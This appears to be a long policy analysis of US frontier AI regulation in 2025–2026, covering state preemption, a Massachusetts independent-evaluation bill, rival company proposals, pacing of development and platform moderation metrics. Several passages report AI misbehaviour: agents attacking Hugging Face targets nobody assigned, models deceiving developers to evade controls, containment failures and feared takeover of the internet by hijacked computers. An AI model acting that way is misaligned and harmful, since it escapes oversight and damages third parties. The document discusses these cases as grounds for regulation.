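*Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (Covarrubias, 2025) lists the main requests in Anthropic (2025) as government testing of models, export controls, laboratory security, energy, government use of AI and tracking of economic effects. The list does not include preemption. Leaving it out did not commit Anthropic to defending state laws, but the company soon had to take a side on the issue.

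### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium came with no federal safety standard, as in the last row of the table above. Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told senators that complying with fifty sets of rules would be very difficult and asked for a light federal framework. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times as too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

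State legislators also lobbied against the moratorium. In one letter, Moore, Farley-Bouvier and colleagues (2025) asked the Massachusetts delegation in Congress to resist it. The signatories included State Senator Barry Finegold, who later sponsored the state's frontier AI provisions. The US Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump tried again that winter. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November and signed an executive order a month later. Under the order, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress replace state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

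The order could not override state laws by itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The National Law Review later cited that footnote as a sign of the limits on the president's power. The task force can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Jung concludes that preemption needs a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

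In its newsletter of 16 March 2026, OpenAI continued to argue for clear national standards over state regulation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic does not oppose preemption in principle, since the draft bill it has pitched to Congress would override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The two companies differ mainly on what states should do while Congress is still deciding.

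### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI turned to the states. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that together become a national standard in practice, making it easier for Congress to write that standard into federal law. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 would codify the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

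Lehane credits California with the basic disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent audits. He wants other states to keep to those elements and warns that further additions would be "policy creep". He thinks CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, should manage major national security risks and carry out highly technical reviews instead of the states, and he wants Congress to strengthen it. He still encourages states to experiment in areas such as youth protection and electricity policy.

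In March 2025, OpenAI wanted relief from state rules on frontier AI in return for voluntary cooperation. It now supports binding laws in three states, one of which requires audits, and says a federal law should require audits too.

But a standard that every state must match works like a ceiling, although no law makes it one. Once three large states agree, OpenAI can describe any stricter fourth state as a source of confusion. The strategy is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill, which departed from the California and New York laws by adding a compulsory audit. If Illinois could improve on the two earlier laws, other states need a better reason than consistency to stop there.

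OpenAI's better reason is that states could handle disclosure and audits while federal experts test the models. That division would be sensible if a federal testing system existed, but federal testing is formally voluntary at present and CAISI is short of money. A state that left testing to the federal government would be relying on a system that Congress has not yet created.

### The Massachusetts bill

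Massachusetts tested the strategy on 24 July 2026, nine days after Lehane published his essay, when the state Senate passed an economic development bill with new rules for frontier developers. An amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added the most important rule, which would have outsiders examine the models themselves.

Under the amendment, a large developer would publish a report at least every 180 days on the catastrophic risks of its models, including any internal model materially more capable than those it had released. The report would have to contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. An auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed the law's other requirements.

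The developer would also have to get an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents. They would judge each type of catastrophic risk for themselves, assess how far the models could automate AI research, and state whether they disagreed with the developer's own report or thought its redactions unjustified. They would publish their findings within 30 days of giving them to the developer.

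Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to Finegold and the committee negotiating the final text, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). OpenAI did not put forward a rival bill. Google also opposed the proposal.

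| | Illinois law, OpenAI's preferred model | Massachusetts Senate proposal, backed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Whether the company follows its own framework and makes the required disclosures | Compliance, and separately how dangerous the models are |
| How often | Once a year | Compliance once a year; danger at least every 120 days |
| Earliest start | 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
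| What the public sees | A yearly summary of the outside review | The auditor's and evaluators' reports, with redactions |

The amendment is stricter about testing than about what happens afterwards. It sets no maximum level of risk, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. The attorney general would receive the compliance audits and set qualifications for evaluators, and could publish ratings of them. A company whose evaluators found a serious danger would face bad publicity and perhaps pressure from customers or federal officials, but it could keep its model on the market.

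The evaluators' independence is another weak point. They would not be allowed to depend financially on the developer, and their pay could not depend on their findings. But the developer would choose them and, unless the state arranged other funding, pay them. An evaluator hoping to be hired again four months later has a reason to be lenient. The amendment calls for the attorney general to explore pooled funding, which would reduce this problem if the legislature or donors provided the money.

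### Would the Massachusetts rule add to the patchwork?

OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that inconsistency between states causes confusion without making anyone safer. But a company could comply with both the Massachusetts and Illinois laws, because Massachusetts would require a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's and add the evaluations. A company that met the Massachusetts rules would have done most of the work for Illinois, so OpenAI's objection is mostly to the stricter rule itself.

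Fowler also compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison is misleading because a car inspector tests the brakes, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety plan. Also, unlike taking an engine apart, evaluating a model does not take it out of service.

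For the same reason, it is unclear how the evaluations would delay the release of models that help defend against hackers, as OpenAI warned they would. The amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Evaluations would take staff time, and qualified evaluators are scarce, so some delay is possible, but OpenAI would need to show how much.

The patchwork argument would become stronger if other states copied the Massachusetts evaluations but changed the details. If five states each required their own evaluation every 120 days, that would add up to about 15 a year, possibly with different methods. States could avoid most of this duplication by accepting one another's reports, or Congress could by setting a single national evaluation requirement. Neither remedy would require Massachusetts to drop the evaluations now.

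Anthropic already publishes regular risk reports and has had METR review them, so the proposal it supports would change less for Anthropic than for its rivals. Anthropic would still give up some control, because the evaluators would publish their own findings with only the redactions the law allows.

Anthropic also sponsored a poll of Massachusetts voters, released on 20 July, just before the Senate vote. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) found that voters broadly support state safety rules and prefer government oversight to self-policing. A sponsored poll is weak evidence of how voters would weigh the rules against their costs, but it shows Anthropic was willing to spend money on the bill.

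### What happened to the bill

The frontier provisions had opponents before the evaluations became the main issue. On 1 July two trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed an earlier version, partly because of its effect on digital services sold across state lines. A week later the House passed its own economic development bill, 148 to 2, with no rules on frontier AI. Governor Maura Healey's original proposal did not include the Senate's safeguards either.

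On 30 July the two chambers appointed six negotiators, including Finegold, to agree on a final text. The end of July was a hard deadline in earlier years, but Healy (2026) explains in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules let the legislature hold formal votes on negotiated bills after that date. Finegold kept arguing for state action, and in October he said that regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards, according to Moberg (2026) in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*.

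The negotiators had still not agreed by 3 December. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the chief House negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, warned that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation, while a Senate negotiator, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. Both chambers must pass a final version by 5 January 2027 or the bill lapses, two days after the federal bills in Congress do. If it passes, it still needs the governor's approval.

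## The binding rules that companies now propose

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about the Massachusetts bill, but both now want Congress to pass binding rules on frontier models. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the company's ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By December, all three current proposals in Congress included that power.

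*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the positions of five developers. Anthropic has gone into the most detail, in three essays by Dario Amodei and in its June outline for a law, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published a public policy agenda the same month that also covers youth safety, jobs and energy (OpenAI, 2026). It has added several papers since. Google set out its plan in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Meta's position comes from Mark Zuckerberg's August essay, and Microsoft's fullest plan is still a blueprint from 2023.

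| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests a model? | The developer and an independent evaluator | CAISI, as the government's central testing body | The developer, which then certifies the model to a new regulator | The government, while training is under way | Outside testers, as part of licensing |
| Who may block it? | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody, in the June plan | Nobody at their own discretion | Nobody | The licensing body |
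| Who audits the company? | Evaluators, perhaps assigned at random | Independent auditors | Established audit firms, once a year | No audits proposed | No audits separate from licensing |
| What must it report? | Risks every six months; serious incidents within 15 days | A safety framework and incidents | A certification before much more capable releases | Security incidents, in cooperation with law enforcement | Yearly transparency reports; large training runs in advance |
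| Should the law slow development? | Yes | Government should support a slowdown that developers agree on | No speed limit in its plan | No fixed delays before release | Licences for data centres that train models |

### Three models for a regulator

The companies differ most over who could stop a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the existing regulators that three chief executives use as models. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and answers to a federal agency. Sam Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. His version would be a US-led forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access to frontier models and markets to make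 them comply.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic now wants more than transparency. Amodei argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide evidence for a better law later, and Amodei thought Mythos's hacking abilities had supplied that evidence. This reasoning is consistent with Anthropic's objections to California's SB 1047. Amodei added that still stricter rules may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

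Axios reported that Amodei wanted an agency able to block releases from its first day. Anthropic's framework is more tentative. In it, the company listed several ways to block or deter dangerous models and wrote that policymakers could begin with a lighter version and revisit it as models improve.

The framework covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but only if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spent $150 million training one very capable model would have no duties. The framework concentrates on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI would cover a broader range of risks.

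### One dangerous model under five plans

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue has trained a model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Testers find that the model could guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, and that they can bypass its safeguards within hours. The developer still wants to release it next month.

Under Anthropic's framework, the developer would have to publish a summary of its test results. An independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models would regularly publish its own assessment of the risk. If either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, the government could seek fines or bar the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the government could restrict access to the model itself.

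However, these remedies apply to models "as deployed", and the framework does not require an evaluator's approval before deployment. The dangerous model could therefore reach customers before anyone intervened, although the government might be able to act sooner if the developer was already using it internally. This is weaker than aviation regulation, which requires approval first.

Amodei's November proposals would close the gap. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models. The government could then block a public release, internal use or even further training if the risk was unacceptable, so it could act on the model in the example even if that model never left the company. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, which Amodei wants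 as protection against arbitrary or secret decisions.

OpenAI's June blueprint would let the developer decide whether to release a model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint's evaluator could not block a release, and policymakers would still have to build most of what the plan needs to work. A developer that had promised adequate safeguards in its own safety framework ought to hold back a model that lacked them. California's SB 53 would let the state penalise the developer for breaking that promise, but the developer would usually judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

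Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), funded by the industry and supervised by the government. A developer would certify its own model to FARO before any "significantly more capable" release. A dangerous model that was only slightly better than the developer's last one might need no certificate. If it did need one, a developer that knew the model had failed a test would have to fix the problem or make a false declaration. FARO would have no discretionary power to refuse.

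Under Hassabis's version, reviews before release would be voluntary at first but might later become mandatory, and developers could not then sell a model without a certificate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator of this type, and that its design would determine whether it worked.

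Under Meta's plan, the government would already have had a partly trained version of the model and help from the company's technical staff in examining it. Officials might have found the danger months before release and begun preparing for it, for example by warning the companies that make DNA to order. That is an advantage over a test at the end of training. But Meta rejects review before release, so the developer could still release the model, and if it published the weights, nobody could take them back.

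Microsoft's 2023 plan would probably be the strictest for this model, because a new regulator would have to license it before deployment. It is unclear whether Microsoft still wants this, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised Hassabis's much lighter proposal this summer.

### Auditors and incident reports

Anthropic proposes more than its rivals do to keep evaluators independent of the developers they assess. Its framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A common fund could pay them. Evaluators would say publicly whether they disagreed with the developer's conclusions and whether its redactions were appropriate.

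Google would have established audit firms check, at first, mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process. These firms know how to audit a procedure, but few are likely to have staff who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Google also asks for three procedural protections for audited companies. Zuckerberg's essay does not mention external audits, but a month later Meta signed the White House accord that calls for them.

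Anthropic proposes California's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents rather than the shorter one in New York and Illinois. It also defines these incidents narrowly. They include the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

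By that definition, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The agents injured nobody and did little economic damage, so the duty to report would have depended on whether they deceived OpenAI and on how officials judged the increase in risk. Anthropic wrote the definition a month before the attack. In November, Amodei asked for disclosure of any "serious incidents" attributed to a model, which could cover such a case if lawmakers defined the term broadly.

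OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, model hosts, businesses that build on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. This makes sense for hacking, because securing a model does little good if the server it runs on is insecure. It would also spread responsibility to organisations that had no part in training the model.

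### OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI asked for stronger federal rules after the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (10 September 2026), Stanciuc reported that the company wanted mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". "Gates" seems to mean that a model must pass an evaluation before release, which would go further than the June blueprint.

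Five days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work, though it had already supported state laws.

Lehane was endorsing parts of the July bill, so his statement is not evidence that OpenAI supports the revised version's power to block models or the provision that leaves stronger state laws in place. That provision conflicts with OpenAI's wish for states to keep to one standard.

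### The case for pacing

In September, Amodei (2026) made his main argument for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying the 2023 models to learning about human psychology from bacteria.

Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents cooperated against targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of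 dollars in damage.

The argument is that if AI accelerates work on capabilities more than work on safety, the gap between what models can do and what developers can control will widen. Slowing capabilities would give safety research time to catch up. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because models are now capable enough to study. If every leading developer slows down together, none has to give up its commercial position.

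In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed two legal limits to pace AI development. One is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help develop its successors. The other would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

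Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many generations of models a company could complete in a year if each generation had to help build the next and all work stopped during the wait.

| Time needed to build the next generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
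|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A 14-day wait has little effect while a new generation takes five months to build, but once AI can do the work in one month, a 90-day wait cuts the number of generations from 12 a year to three. The rule therefore has the most effect in the situation Amodei fears most. In practice it would slow development less than the table suggests, since staff could keep working with older models during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly greater" on its own.

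Amodei had considered slowing the whole industry with a cap on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, under which an agency would stop a model that passed a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh points out that thresholds reward a company for making its models safer, because it can proceed once its safeguards are good enough. A cap would hold back careful and careless companies alike. But computing power is easy to count, while an agency would need considerable expertise to judge abilities and safeguards.

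Parekh describes the combination of thresholds and a power to stop training as close to a licence to train. The government could stop the training of a model that posed no imminent danger. This goes much further than blocking a release, but it is more logical if the worst accidents could happen inside a company.

### OpenAI's version

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to prove their safeguards before each increase in capability.

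The proposal is hard to test. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, because the limits would be "evolving". He also noted that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would score 10. Two models with the same perplexity can use their knowledge very differently, depending on their later training, so perplexity is a poor guide to whether people could control a model.

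Downes is too harsh in one respect, because a limit that rises only when safeguards improve is still a limit. Someone must enforce it, though, and according to Parekh the essay gives government no role and specifies no waiting period or penalty. In its earlier paper on cyber defence, OpenAI did mention government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring, and promised detailed proposals on pacing soon.

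### Slowing down without a law

Both companies have delayed some of their own work. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Parekh reports that the company also disclosed, in its November essay, that it had paused training of its most capable models that month. These may be parts of one decision, but halting a rollout protects the public from a finished model, which staff may still be using internally, while pausing training slows the arrival of more capable models.

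Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay, so investors evidently did not expect it to cost the company much.

These delays show that developers can slow down without a law and survive commercially. They are weaker evidence that a voluntary system would last, because each company chose when to stop and when to restart, and a delay of about six weeks is far shorter than the one or two years Amodei hopes to gain.

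Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since a single company that defected could put the public at risk. Agreements between companies to slow down may also conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

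### The objections to pacing

Many critics object to who would decide the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company then winning the race. Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the plan. The objection is fair against an agreement between companies. It is weaker against Amodei's November proposals, which would have a public agency decide, although companies could still influence the rules Congress wrote.

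A waiting period is also difficult to verify, because it applies to work inside the company, where a breach would leave no public trace. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators in each company with roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors have long had in banks. Anthropic committed to this in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

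These arrangements make a speed limit more practical than it was a year ago. But METR works inside both companies, so the industry already relies on the same few evaluators. A developer can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. A law would have to guarantee evaluators access and pay for many more of them.

Another objection is that China would catch up. Zuckerberg argues that even a month's delay could threaten the American lead. His argument applies more strongly to pacing than to a short review before release, because pacing slows development itself. Amodei would try to slow China too, with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. He also wants talks with the Chinese government. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the terms he suggested in September.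 They include tests before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a ban on uses such as designing biological weapons.

The two halves of this plan conflict, because China has less reason to accept a limit on the pace of AI development while the United States restricts its access to chips. LawAI proposes easing those restrictions in exchange for pacing. That might make an agreement more attractive, but it would give up America's main advantage in return for promises that are hard to verify. Unilateral pacing makes sense only if the American lead is long enough to use part of it for safety, and Amodei believes it is.

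Other critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's proposals but objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the industry so that rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that staying ahead also pushes rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's practices are inadequate. If they are, getting rivals to match them achieves too little to justify the faster pace.

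Another weakness of waiting periods is that the extra time helps only if companies use it for safety. A developer could spend a 90-day wait preparing a larger training run. Capability thresholds address this better because the developer must improve its safeguards before it can continue.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive.

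The draft differs both from the framework Anthropic had published in June and from the principles Amodei published six weeks after the leak.

| | June framework | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies as an evaluator | Evaluators certify their independence; government may license and rate them | Evaluators certify themselves, without standards or licences | Government agencies or bodies they license |
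| Who can block a model | An agency, or a court at its request | Only a federal court | The government, through a defined procedure |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden only where a rigorous federal law takes their place | Overridden | Free to go further in most areas |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which developers the law covers; agency rules possible | No power for the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or safe models | An agency applies capability thresholds |

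Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators who certify themselves would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Honest evaluators would lose business to lenient ones, and without standards the government would struggle to exclude the worst evaluators.

Blocking a model would be slow. If an evaluator confirmed that the model in the earlier example could help make a biological weapon, the Commerce Department would still have to build its own detailed case and take it to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

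Anthropic's draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave other state laws, such as those on child safety, in place. The July FRONTIER Act did much the same. But Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which is why Calvin thinks it would probably weaken existing protections. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

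Some of the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security and on the risks from automated AI research. The draft also deals with containment failures, in which a model escapes the environment meant to isolate it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote it before the public knew how serious such failures could be.

There is also a reasonable case for involving the courts, since the June export controls gave Anthropic good reason to want the courts' protection from an official with a grudge. Hashim and Mowshowitz both think that fear of such an official influenced the draft, and that Anthropic let it outweigh the need to restrain the industry as a whole.

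The June framework protected companies from arbitrary decisions without giving up so much. It listed court enforcement as one option, but suggested temporary orders or faster lawsuits when a catastrophe was imminent. It also suggested that the agency act only on specific violations, including an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. That would have limited officials' discretion and given the evaluator's finding legal consequences, whereas under the leaked draft the same finding would not bind anyone.

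The preemption clause is the hardest to reconcile with the framework. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" the framework proposed. A law with self-certified evaluators and no standards falls well short of that condition.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Imprecise drafting could explain the clause on state courts, but it is a less convincing explanation for the rules on evaluators and blocking, which involved clear choices.

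Amodei's November essay went much further than Cimino's reply. It called for licensed testers, a government power to block models and a federal law that mainly sets minimum standards. Amodei also wrote that companies that comply with regulation should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These positions answer most of the critics, but bill text would be better evidence of what Anthropic will ask lawmakers to pass.

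### Who should write the standards?

Most of the companies' plans let the developer decide what counts as safe enough. Under Anthropic's framework, each developer writes its own safety policy, and under Google's plan, auditors would begin by checking a company against its own process. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations rejected this approach in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They asked Congress to give the power to set binding safety standards to "the government, not AI companies", and called for outside examination of models both before companies use them internally and before they release them. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so the demand has support beyond specialists in AI safety.

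Pielemeier and colleagues cite an article by Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with the five companies, as an example of competitors' resistance to the recent calls for regulation. The article is about who gets to define the rules for AI. Axios also reported that start-ups and developers of open models would find a complex certification process much harder than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would.

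Exempting small developers, as Anthropic's framework does, would spare them the cost but would not settle who writes the rules. A company that outgrew the exemption would have to meet standards based on its largest rivals' methods. This criticism applies more to Google's plan than to one with a public regulator, because the industry would fund the body that receives the certificates.

Government standards would address both Cohere's question and the civil-society groups' demand, but officials would have to write them while the science of testing is still at an early stage. A standard that named particular tests could soon be out of date, as Anthropic found with its own policy. Legislators could instead define the result a developer must achieve, such as keeping a model from giving an untrained person working instructions for a weapon, and let the regulator update the tests. Of the bills now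 before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the groups' demand because it combines government safety standards with the power to block models that fail them.

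## What platforms and chatbot makers claim about content moderation

Platforms present many of their claims about content moderation as figures in transparency reports. Companies can count the harm involved because users encounter it every day, whereas the catastrophes that safety frameworks address have mostly not happened. Chatbot makers publish fewer figures and mostly describe their rules.

### What the figures measure

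Most transparency reports rely on four figures. The first is the number of posts, videos or accounts removed. Prevalence is the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The proactive rate is the share of removals the company made before any user reported the content. The error rate is the share of removals that were mistakes. Meta instead publishes precision, the share of removals that were correct, so 91% precision means a 9% error rate.

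Suppose users publish 10,000 posts that break a platform's rules. The platform removes 4,000 of them, including 3,920 before anyone reports them. Its proactive rate is 98% because the rate counts only posts the platform removed, but 60% of the rule-breaking posts stay up.

Now suppose the platform cuts back its automatic removals. The table assumes that each rule-breaking post left up gets 500 views, that removed posts get none, and that users view 6 billion posts in total.

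| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Removed before any report | 3,920 | 1,960 |
| Harmless posts removed by mistake | 400 | 100 |
| Proactive rate | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 91% | 95% |
| Prevalence | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 60% | 80% |

The platform could truthfully announce that it had cut its mistakes by 75% and kept its proactive rate at 98%, even though its users would see a third more rule-breaking content.

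Facebook's figures on hate speech had a similar gap in 2021. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) put the proactive rate at over 97%. But leaked documents indicated that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content that year, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Rosen, then Meta's vice-president of integrity, conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that prevalence, then about 0.05% for hate speech, was a better measure because Facebook also reduces the reach of suspected hate speech that it doesn't remove.

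Prevalence is the most useful of the four figures, but it has limits. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that reviewers label a sample of views that excludes private messages, and that the measure treats harm as proportional to views. A death threat that only its target reads therefore counts as a single view. For bullying, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts only cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. Prevalence also depends on a company's rules. If the company permits something it used to ban, prevalence falls even though users see the same posts.

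Tonneau and colleagues independently checked Twitter's enforcement. In its last transparency report before Elon Musk bought it in 2022, Twitter presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. The researchers collected all 375 million public tweets from one day that September, and trained native speakers labeled 540,000 of them. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter was barely more likely to remove a hateful tweet than a harmless one, but it was about 29 percentage points more likely to remove a scam, so it could evidently find and remove content at scale when it made that a priority.

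### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had been making too many mistakes and censoring too much, and that its fact-checkers had been politically biased. Meta's Joel Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be wrong. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* describes Meta as frustrated by error rates but also afraid of retribution from Trump, who was about to take office.

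Meta stopped paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and replaced them with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. It dropped several restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. It also stopped scanning most new posts for less serious violations and relied on users to report them. It continued to scan for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud.

By August, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Part of that drop probably came from removing less content. A company that removes half as many posts with the same error rate makes half as many mistakes without becoming more accurate.

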